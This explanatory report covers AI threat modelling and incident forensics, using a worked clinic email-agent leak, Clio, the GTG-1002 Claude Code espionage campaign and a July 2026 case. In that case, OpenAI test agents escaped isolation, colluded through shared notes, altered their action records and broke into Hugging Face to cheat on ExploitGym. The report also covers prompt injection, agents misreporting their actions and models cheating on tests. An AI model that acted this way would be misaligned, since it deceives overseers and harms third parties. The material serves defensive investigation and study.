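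| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning of data or models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (overloading the model or running up its costs) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain weaknesses | No | No | No |
| Improper handling of the model's output | No | No | No |
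| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| Leakage of the standing instructions | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The first method, which adds a set of known machine learning attacks to STRIDE, missed prompt injection in a system whose main input is mail from outsiders. The gap under excessive agency is just as important. OWASP uses that term for systems that give a model more permissions or independence than it needs, as the clinic's system does with its unlimited search and sending tools. If the clinic's analysts had used one of these three catalogues without first checking permissions, they might have listed the hostile email but overlooked the permissions that make it dangerous.

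Seven of the company's developers then read the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with a software tool. One developer said of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions.

The researchers studied one system, didn't attack it, and had to judge which threats matched which OWASP risk. A "yes" in the table means that analysts using the method raised the subject, but not necessarily that they found the weakness a real attacker would use.

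### Language models as analysts

If human analysts miss threats because there are too many to consider, a language model might help. The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from the easier task of sorting threats into categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports that the best of five models was 72% accurate at sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations, including models adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were inconsistent and too small to make the results reliable.

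Sorting threats that someone has already described is a different task from finding them. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable disagreements, since a single threat, such as prompt injection, can fit several STRIDE categories.

Models look more useful when they work through a fixed set of prompts and people review the output. Hong and colleagues found them effective at going through STPA's checklist for the trail app because they explored each possible failure systematically. But in the STPA experiments in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), the share of wrong items rose steadily as the researchers added extraction prompts. Further queries to validate each item removed some of the false ones.

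Models may also judge severity differently from people. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models from 2025 rated cybersecurity risks lower on average than human experts did. Nobody knows the true risks in such scenarios, so this doesn't prove that the models were wrong. But a clinic that let a model rank its misuse cases might postpone a safeguard that a specialist would have put first.

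The analysis tool is itself an AI system with vulnerabilities. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards including an unlogged model call and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If the clinic pasted a supplier's documentation into such a tool, hidden text in the documentation could make the model leave out the supplier's weaknesses, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

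### What full STPA studies have added

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. One, under development in the Netherlands, predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in premature babies and alerts the doctor, who makes the final decision. A plain list of the system's risks would probably begin with inaccurate predictions and biased training data.

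The researchers identified a misdiagnosis that could happen even if the model passed an audit of its accuracy and fairness. A doctor who doesn't understand why the alarm sounded might trust it too much or order the wrong test. The researchers also had to ask whether doctors would be free to ignore the alarm. If the hospital required doctors to follow it, the software would in effect control them, even if it was labelled decision support in the design documents. Preventing the misdiagnosis would then require a different safeguard, because training doctors to question the alarm is of little use if they can't overrule it.

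The other two systems were an algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to make storyboards. For the image generators, the researchers found that a model's developers often had no way to communicate with the people who assembled its training data. They also described how a harmful image could get through because the person responsible for safety requirements had too little time to review the data before launch. Testing the finished model would not reveal either of these causes.

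In all three systems, one recurring kind of cause was that a model can change through retraining, an update or a wider range of uses, so that its safeguards no longer fit. Conventional STPA usually assumes that a system's capabilities are fixed. The clinic rents its model, so the provider could change the model and make the clinic's analysis out of date without the clinic changing anything.

It is harder to say how much of this a skilled analyst would have missed by simply listing possible problems. No second team analysed the same systems with a simpler method, and the lead author carried out all three analyses before checking them against the literature and with experts. The work also took a lot of effort. The insulin study required monthly meetings over eight months, and the image study required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the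 analysts' own values and assumptions affect the result, and suggest choosing several analysts who differ and comparing their lists.

Even a requirement derived from careful analysis needs review. For their calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues derived the requirement that notification emails contain only an event's time, location, title and description, and no private information unless the user has authorised it. But they also note that meeting titles can leak sensitive information. If someone has titled an appointment "chemotherapy", the first half of the requirement allows the title in the email, while the second half forbids it without the user's authorisation.

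### When to stop, and what to fix first

An analysis has no natural stopping point. The publishing system's diagrams averaged only about 14 elements, but a list of every threat to every element would have averaged 214 entries. Scandariato and colleagues estimated that one analyst would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest. Even that list would cover only the threats in the catalogue. STPA has no comparable reference list to check an analysis against because, as *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* points out, no structured dataset of STPA results exists.

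Two separate teams can at least estimate what they have missed, using a calculation that ecologists use to count animals. If the first team finds n₁ threats, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose the clinic's two teams find 20 and 15 threats, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 50 threats. The teams have found 29 of them, so about 21 remain. The formula assumes that every threat is equally easy to find, but in practice both teams will find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. So a small overlap is a good reason to continue, while a large one is only weak evidence that the teams can stop.

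It is also uncertain which problems to fix first, because few organisations know how often each misuse happens. Touzet and colleagues observe that most public estimates of AI risk measure what a model can do. They regard a capability score as an input to a risk estimate, which must also account for who would attack, whom they would target and how the harm would follow. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe harms from AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but say that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited.

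The clinic could choose the top of its list without such data, but the middle is harder. Patients who share an address with a relative might be 1% of the total or 20%, and the analysts can't work out the share by reasoning alone.

### What records of real use show

Records of use can supply some of these frequencies, and they also reveal uses that nobody listed. But they contain people's private conversations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a system called Clio to study these conversations in aggregate (*Clio*, 2024).

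Clio has a language model write a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and instructs it to leave out identifying details. It then groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarizes each cluster. It discards clusters with too few conversations or users; the minimum might be 50 conversations. Another model then rates each summary from 1 to 5 for personal information. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy for people to browse.

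Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics and reported that it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real conversations, the clusters included dream interpretation and help with running games of *Dungeons & Dragons*, uses that few designers of a business assistant would have expected. Clio also exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, and the pattern was visible only across accounts.

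The 94% applies to recognising topics. It doesn't measure what share of real misuse Clio catches, which would require knowing about all the misuse. The privacy protections also limit what an analyst can see. If a single blackmailer were trying to get records out of the clinic's assistant, the minimum cluster size would hide those conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack designed to get past the protections and extract private information from Clio's output.

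### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Investigators at AI companies also look at individual accounts when they suspect abuse. In November 2025, Anthropic published its account of an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and, over the next ten days, traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities.

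According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code, its tool for programming with AI agents, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers told the model it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

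A use-case analysis could have predicted this kind of misuse, since a tool that helps security testers will also help attackers. Choosing a safeguard in advance is much harder. Penetration testers make the same requests for honest reasons, so the company can't simply remove the function, and each request reveals little about the user's intent. The combination of requests over time distinguished the campaign, and only someone with the usage records could see it.

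Outside security researchers questioned the account, mainly because Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the network addresses or file signatures that defenders normally use to look for the same attacker in their own systems. Some also doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed, because such tools often fail in ordinary use. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected one claim about speed, from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

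The dispute over independence is hard for outsiders to settle. A victim can establish from its own logs that someone broke in, but the 80–90% figure depends on the attackers' conversations with the model and on how Anthropic counted the work. Anthropic has those conversations and an interest in how the public sees its products. The problem extends beyond this campaign. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies when they report growing evidence that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations.

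The clinic is in a better position with its own assistant, because it keeps the log. Staff could read a random sample of a few hundred emails and count how many concern urgent symptoms, come from relatives or contain instructions aimed at the model. If 300 emails contained no such instructions, the clinic could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its emails contain them. At 200 emails a day, there could still be almost two such emails a day.

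## How an AI incident is investigated

One Monday evening, a stranger emails the clinic under the subject "Blood test". He asks about opening hours and tells the assistant to find the patient's file and send it to him. The next morning, a patient writes under the same subject to ask whether her results have arrived. The mail software treats emails with the same subject as one conversation, so it gives the model both. The assistant finds the patient's blood results and sends them to the stranger. On Thursday, a receptionist notices the message in the sent mail.

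The incident looks like prompt injection, but the assistant may have ignored the injected instruction and answered the wrong person in a conversation with two correspondents. The clinic needs to know which happened because, if it was prompt injection, the attacker may have tried the same thing on other patients, whereas a misdirected reply points to a fault in the clinic's own mail software.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and set out what investigators with white-box, grey-box and black-box access can do in each phase. They call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", so the clinic should treat it as a checklist.

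### Collecting evidence before it disappears

Digital investigators traditionally collect the most short-lived evidence first, so on an ordinary computer they copy the memory before the disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, and the table shows it applied to the clinic.

| Evidence, shortest-lived first | What destroys it | Who could collect it after the clinic's leak |
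|---|---|---|
| Working memory of the chips that run the model | The next request may overwrite it | The provider, but only if it was already recording |
| The assembled context (all the text the model received) | The end of the request, unless software saves it | The clinic, if its log holds the full text |
| Tool calls and network traffic in transit | They pass in moments | The clinic, if it was already capturing them |
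| Main memory of the computers that run the agent's software | Continued use or a restart | The clinic, with ordinary forensic tools |
| Logs of requests and responses | Deletion when the retention period ends | The clinic and the provider, each for its own logs |
| The document store | Every added, changed or removed document | The clinic |
| Saved traces and the agent's stored memory | Deletion or overwriting | The clinic, if its software keeps them |
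| The model's weights | Little, unless the provider discards an old version | The provider |
| Training data and records of how the model was built | Little | The provider |

By Thursday, little remains of the first four unless the clinic's software was already saving them on Tuesday. The assembled context is the most important of these, because without it the clinic would have both emails in its mailbox but no proof that the model received them together.

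A white-box investigator can in principle collect everything that still exists, including the training data, though in this case the provider would also need the clinic's log and document store. The clinic, with grey-box access, can collect the records of its own deployment. A regulator with black-box access starts with the leaked message and whatever the clinic hands over. It has to ask the provider for anything more, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that there is no standard procedure for such requests.

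The provider's copy of the inputs and outputs may not last long either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. A clinic might choose such an agreement to protect its patients, but it would then lose a second copy of the evidence. The paper recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if an investigation begins, and setting a longer initial period for agents that do riskier work.

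The order of volatility puts whoever suffers the harm at a disadvantage. The evidence closest to the event is lost unless somebody arranged beforehand to record it, and the provider usually holds the evidence that lasts. The patient in this example has no access to the context, the trace or the weights, and may know only what the clinic tells her. The clinic has more access, but it can't inspect the model even if it suspects that someone tampered with the training data.

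### Preserving evidence while the model changes

Investigators have to show that nobody altered the evidence after they collected it. They keep a chain of custody, a record of who held each item, when, and what they did with it. They also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A white-box investigator can hash the weights and the training data. The clinic can hash its log and a copy of its document store, but the store changes daily, so a copy made on Thursday shows only that day's documents. A regulator can preserve the outputs it has seen, their times, and whatever model version name the provider reports.

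A hash can reveal only edits made after it was computed, so some developers build recorders that seal each run when it ends. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that captures an agent's calls to models and tools, then adds a digital signature and a timestamp. The signature lets an auditor detect later changes, but it can't show that the record is complete. By default, the agent keeps running when the recorder has an error, which is sensible for a business that needs its agent to keep working but bad for an investigator, because the record may have gaps. *NovaFabric* presents no new measurements of how well the recorder performs.

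The rented model is harder to preserve as evidence. An investigator who has copied a hard disk can examine the same copy a year later, but the clinic has no copy of the model, and the provider may replace it without telling anyone. If that happened on Wednesday, the clinic would spend Thursday testing a different model from the one that leaked the results. The provider might still have the old version, or might have deleted it.

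Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", in which the provider would supply a verifiable, timestamped statement linking an output to the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents behind it. A version name in a log is weaker evidence because the customer can't check that the name still refers to the same model. Until providers offer such statements, the clinic should first ask the provider on Thursday to identify the version that produced Tuesday's answer and keep a copy of it.

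### Candidate causes and contributing factors

Once the evidence is safe, the investigators list every cause that could explain the leak. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list mostly attacks, but they also include harm that occurs without an attack. The table adapts their list to the clinic and omits a few causes, such as a jailbreak.

| Candidate cause | How it could have led to the leak | Evidence that would help to test it |
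|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Someone planted examples that make the model release records in certain situations | The training data, or the same behaviour in other customers' systems |
| A corrupted document store | A stored letter told the assistant where to send the results | The documents retrieved on Tuesday |
| Prompt injection by email | The model followed the stranger's instruction | The assembled context, and replays with and without his email |
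| A model change | An update made the model worse at telling correspondents apart | The provider's change log, and runs from before and after the update |
| A weak permission check | The sending tool accepted an address that wasn't on file | The tool's settings |
| No attack | The assistant answered the wrong person in the conversation | Replays with the stranger's email but without the instruction in it |

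Several of these causes can apply at once. The clinic already knows that its permission check was weak, but each of the other causes could have sent the results to the stranger only if the tool accepted his address. Finding the weak check therefore doesn't show whether there was an attack.

AI systems sometimes cause harm without being attacked. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unrequested changes and left the computer unusable. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) is about agents that operate a computer and cause serious harm after receiving harmless inputs.

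How investigators test the candidate causes depends on their access to the system. White-box investigators can compare the weights with a known good version, look for signs of a planted trigger, or estimate which training examples influenced an output. These techniques are approximate in large models, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications, not proof. Grey-box investigators can still rule out causes. In the invented case of the financial assistant, the firm finds that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the harm by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured. Black-box investigators have to probe the system from outside or build an imitation of it, so they may be unable to tell a planted trigger from an injected email.

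Ezell and colleagues offer a different way of organising causes, borrowed partly from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain that may run from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. They distinguish three kinds of factor for agents:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model. At the clinic, the software joined two people's emails because the subjects matched.
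- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task and its setting, including the tools and information available. The stranger's email is one, and the unrestricted sending tool is another.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The assistant may have misunderstood the email as an instruction, or understood both emails and put the wrong address on its reply.

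Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. The framework mainly helps investigators avoid stopping at the first plausible culprit. If the clinic blamed only the stranger, it would block his address but leave the joined conversations and the sending tool unchanged.

System factors can be hard to identify even with full access. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem. This explanation was tentative even though the company had the model's weights, the training data and a record of the changes.

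Ezell and colleagues also apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. They could tell from public information that Microsoft's software had failed to filter the email and the output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. To investigate further, they would need the logs, the reasoning text and the documentation of Microsoft's defences.

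### Searching long traces

The clinic also has to find out whether the same thing happened to other patients. At 200 emails a day, 90 days of logs contain about 18,000 runs, far too many for its staff to read. Evaluators of AI agents have a similar problem, and most of the available guidance comes from them.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that analysts start with a broad question, organise the logs, and read some of them before automating anything. They can read a few transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others, and they should deliberately include rare but important cases. They then narrow the question, build an automated scanner, and check it before relying on its counts.

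In their worked example, models did unexpectedly badly on a set of security exercises. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that the models were declining key steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some of these refusals but missed others that were worded differently, so the researchers had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At the clinic, a keyword search for "forward" would also fail, because an attacker can phrase the instruction in many other ways.

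Scanners built on language models make other mistakes. They sometimes report content that isn't there, so Dubois and colleagues have them cite the relevant passage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* includes a check for a similar failure, in which an automatic summary describes actions the agent never took. Long transcripts also cause errors, and splitting them into parts can help. Human raters should then label a sample of runs, including some the scanner passed as harmless, without seeing the scanner's answers.

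That last check matters most for the clinic. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends minimising missed cases when searching for rare, serious events, since people can quickly discard a few false alarms. Suppose the clinic's scanner flags 40 runs, and staff read 300 of the others at random without finding a leak. As with the earlier sample of 300 emails, almost 1% of the rest could still contain one, or up to about 180 runs. Ordinary software is better at catching this particular harm, because it can compare every recipient with the patient's address on file.

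Reading logs can also clear an agent of blame. Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark that simulates airline customer service and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as instructions that contradicted the expected answer. When they excluded those tasks, the average score of 13 models on a strict test of consistency rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They also insist that the log contain the agent's full instructions. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether the clinic's assistant broke a rule or never received it.

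### Tracing one leak back to its source

Finding the harmful run is easier than finding the step that caused the harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives an example in which an injected message leads a customer-support agent to issue a refund. The visible failure is the tool call that pays the money, but the agent decided to make that call a step earlier. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, the best method of judging transcripts picked the responsible step about 14% of the time. Newer models may do better, but reading a transcript still can't show what would have happened without a given step.

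*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) describes three existing ways to trace an agent's harmful action to its cause, each of which can go wrong. An investigator can follow data from one tool call to the next, score how much each piece of text contributed to the action, or remove a piece of text and see whether the action still occurs. In one example, an agent is publishing software when it reads instructions on a web page to register an attacker's access key and then clear its own memory. Following the data does not connect these steps, because clearing the memory needs no information from the earlier calls. Removing text can wrongly implicate harmless text, because a change to the legitimate task may also prevent the final step.

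Yao and colleagues' tool compares each of an agent's tool calls with what the user's request would normally require, then works backwards through the calls that don't fit. It located the call that brought in the malicious text in 94.17% of test cases. The test logs mixed successful attacks from two research datasets with 9,000 ordinary tool calls, so real logs may be harder to trace. The tool also needs a suspicious action to start from, an unaltered log, and the agent's reasoning text, which may be unreliable.

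A trace may also be too coarse to identify the exact point of entry. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) follows an analyst investigating an AI research assistant that wrote a report containing false information. The analyst considers three causes: a fabrication by the model, manipulated web pages, and a poisoned document collection. The analyst can rule out the first two from the trace, but it doesn't show which part of the program loaded the poisoned document, leaving 1,518 possible places in the code.

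Cai and colleagues built a tool that groups such places by the kind of source they read from. It found the right one in all eight attack incidents they studied, across five applications. An administrator can then remove the one bad file from a collection of hundreds, or a developer can add the missing log entry before the next incident. The tool covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, which excludes the clinic's assistant because it chooses its own next step.

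### Checking the model's own account

On Thursday, the manager asks the assistant why it sent the results to the stranger, and it answers that he was the patient's authorised representative. The answer is weak evidence because the question starts a new run. Unless the software supplies Tuesday's trace, the model has no record of the event and generates an explanation that only sounds plausible. Even with the trace, it would interpret the record much as an outsider would.

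The reasoning text from Tuesday is better evidence because the model produced it before it acted. The text may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models whose reasoning text described how to cheat on a test, and which then cheated. The researchers also warn that such text doesn't always reflect the process behind the answer, and that training a model not to write about bad behaviour can teach it to hide the behaviour.

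Investigators can therefore check each statement against records that the model didn't write. If Tuesday's reasoning text calls the stranger a representative, they can check whether the patient's record lists one. If it mentions a search for one blood test, they can compare that with the search the software ran. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region while its tool call specified Ashburn.

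Vispute and Kadam propose recording an AI agent's tool calls, commands and file changes independently of the agent, in logs it can read but can't alter. A program then compares these logs with the agent's account to find mismatched, invented or missing actions. This can establish what the agent did, but it doesn't verify the agent's stated reasons. Vispute and Kadam are still testing the wider system.

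An investigator can identify an agent's sources correctly and still lack the evidence to support that finding. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two language models examine 64 actions by agents in a simulated bank. The agents cited their sources with labels such as "in-3", and in one condition the researchers withheld the table linking labels to records. Without that table, nobody could identify the cited source in 28 cases, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet, one of the two models, still named a source in 26 of those cases and guessed correctly in 22.

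An investigator who guesses correctly still has no evidence to show a court. When Yun and colleagues supplied the table, both readers gave more answers that were supported by the evidence. The clinic should therefore store both the contents of the emails and documents and the links to them from the assistant's citations.

The clinic can also use the trace to check where an address first appeared. If the stranger's address appears only in his email before the message went out, that email is the only recorded source of the address. This doesn't show whether the assistant obeyed him or replied to him by mistake, but the search request might. The patient asked about one blood test, while the stranger demanded her whole file. A search for the blood test fits either explanation, but a search for the whole file is strong evidence that the assistant followed the injected instruction.

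### Replaying the leak

In a replay, investigators run the system again on recorded inputs. The clinic sets up a copy with Tuesday's instructions and a document store restored from that night's backup. It replaces the sending tool with one that only records what would have been sent. It then runs the conversation 50 times with both emails and 50 times without the stranger's email.

| Emails given to the model | Replays | Leaks to an outside address |
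|---|---|---|
| The patient's and the stranger's | 50 | 14 |
| The patient's only | 50 | 0 |

If the stranger's email made no difference, the chance that all 14 leaks would fall in the first group is about 1 in 47,000. The leak rate is probably between 17% and 42% with his email and below 6% without it (both at 95% confidence). This is strong evidence that the email is a sufficient trigger, meaning that adding it to this system is enough to produce leaks in some runs, though not necessarily all. Other emails might do the same.

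A few clean replays are weak evidence, as are a few failed attacks. If a system leaks in 28% of runs, two replays will both be clean about half the time. Yun and colleagues report running into this problem in an earlier experiment, where they had only one suitable incident. They replayed it twice unchanged and twice with the suspect input removed. None of the four replays reproduced the incident, so they could not tell whether removing the input had any effect.

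The clinic's comparison also doesn't show how the email causes the leak, because removing the email removes both the instruction and the second correspondent. A third set of 50 replays should keep the email but delete the instruction. If the leaks stop, the instruction is responsible. If they continue at the same rate, the assistant is probably confusing the two correspondents, and the clinic has a fault to fix even if the stranger meant harm.

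Other researchers use similar controls. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method for test environments where the same action always has the same result. The method restores the state just before a chosen action, substitutes a different action, and lets the agent continue. It compares the outcome with that of a placebo run, which reinserts the original action by the same procedure to show how much the outcome varies just from rerunning the agent. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one document from an agent's search results, replaying from that point, and attributing every later difference to the deletion. If the model varies between runs, this attribution needs repeated replays, since a single difference might be chance. *MemAudit* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's stored memory. It ranks suspect entries by replaying without each one, then tests the system with the worst removed.

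A small change can quickly make a replay diverge from the original run. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web-browsing agent's original choice of action and ran the agent again. The original and altered runs had the same next action only 28.1% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared only about half their words. If the clinic's assistant makes a search in a replay that it didn't make on Tuesday, the log has no result to return. NovaFabric's replay mode for recorded results then stops with an error. The clinic's restored document store can supply a result, but the quality of the replay is then limited by the quality of the backup.

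Even a well-controlled replay tests the current system, which may have changed since the incident. If the provider updated the model on Wednesday, the 28% figure would describe the new model. Tuesday's model might have ignored such instructions almost every time but often confused two correspondents, a fault that the update fixed. Investigators relying on the replays would then blame the instruction when the real cause was the confusion.

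A changed document store could mislead the clinic in the same way. For example, Tuesday's search may have retrieved a laboratory letter containing its own hidden instruction, which someone then deleted before the nightly backup. The replays would show that the email can cause a leak, but not that the letter caused this one. A trace that includes the retrieved documents would contain the letter, so the clinic should compare every document in the trace with the restored store before starting the replays.

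If the provider confirms that the model is the same, and the documents and settings match, the replays say more about Tuesday. Let p₁ be the leak rate with the email and p₀ the rate without it. Among leaks in runs that contain the email, the share that would not have happened without it is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

This comes to 79% with the observed 28% for p₁ and a cautious 6% for p₀, or 100% with the observed rate of zero for p₀. The calculation fails if the model or documents have changed, because neither rate then describes the system as it was on Tuesday.

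### Reporting what the evidence supports

An investigation report must withstand challenges to its methods and chain of custody, and be clear to readers without technical training. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect white-box investigators to be able to give a detailed causal account, though these investigators may struggle to explain their techniques to a court. Grey-box investigators can usually offer a partial reconstruction with probabilities. Black-box investigators should describe the behaviour they observed and say plainly that they couldn't establish its cause. The field has no agreed vocabulary for this uncertainty, so it helps to grade each finding separately.

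The clinic's report might contain these findings, assuming that Tuesday's log is complete and that the provider hasn't yet answered:

| Finding | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sent the patient's results to the stranger | The tool log and the mail server's records agree | High |
| The address came from the stranger's email | It appears nowhere else in the trace before the message | High |
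| The sending tool accepted addresses that weren't on file | The tool's settings on Tuesday | High |
| The stranger's email can trigger a leak in the system as tested | 14 of 50 replays with it, 0 of 50 without it | High |
| The stranger's email triggered the leak on Tuesday | The trace and the replays, if the model is unchanged | Medium, until the provider confirms the version |
| Nobody planted this behaviour in the model's training | The clinic can't examine the weights or training data | Not established |

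Ezell and colleagues would add the exact model and system version, settings that affect randomness, and a description of each tool. They suggest removing personal information from the logs in the report and keeping the full logs for investigators who ask. If the clinic has to notify its patient or a regulator before the provider replies, its first report should state that the fifth finding depends on the model version and could still change.

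## Three investigations of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability, and it ran the agents in an environment designed to isolate them from each other and from the internet. The agents escaped this isolation and altered some records of their actions. According to OpenAI, by 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

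Hugging Face announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and published a longer technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI released its incident report on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It worked with Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation that also published the report.

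| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Victim | Developer and operator of the agents | Outside investigators |
| Main evidence | About 17,600 recovered actions, and its own servers | Security alerts, system records and agents' transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Who set the questions | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and OpenAI, by agreement |
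| Access to the main model | None | Full, until it shut the model down | None |

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, and several warnings together pointed to a break-in. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which helped it rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, when it would usually take days.

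Hugging Face first tried commercial providers' models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the real attack commands that filled the log. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki in November that the company had tried several models before settling on an open one.

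The technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to the extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026). The agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, more than a quarter of the total, were mostly preparation.

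The total is a minimum because it counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. It recovered them from the agents' logs on a code sandbox (a rented environment for running programs), so anything the agents did elsewhere might be missing. Hugging Face also described its intruder as "an autonomous AI agent", although about 700 agents took part. Its first disclosure mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, but a victim that sees commands arriving at its servers can't easily tell how many agents are sending them.

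On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the intrusion. It suggested a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but both guesses were wrong. By the time the timeline came out, the company knew that the agents were OpenAI's, but it still had to infer their purpose. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the agents expected Hugging Face to host ExploitGym's solutions and broke in to cheat on the test.

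Hugging Face was much better placed to establish the damage. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company found the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggested links to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. It found no tampering with public models. Wolf said in November that the agents had stolen no critical information, but that is a matter of judgement, since OpenAI's report includes the four private code repositories.

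### OpenAI's alerts and the matching credentials

OpenAI owned the agents, the models and the computers they ran on, but did not connect them to the intrusion until four days after Hugging Face announced it. According to OpenAI's report, the first signs appeared in May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on a shared internal service. By 26 May, some had used that service to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team observed an agent both leaving notes and reaching the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff had missed the agents' collusion for weeks.

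On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to systematic probing of its research network. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The agents kept using the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day, OpenAI tightened the rules for using the service. The company restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way out.

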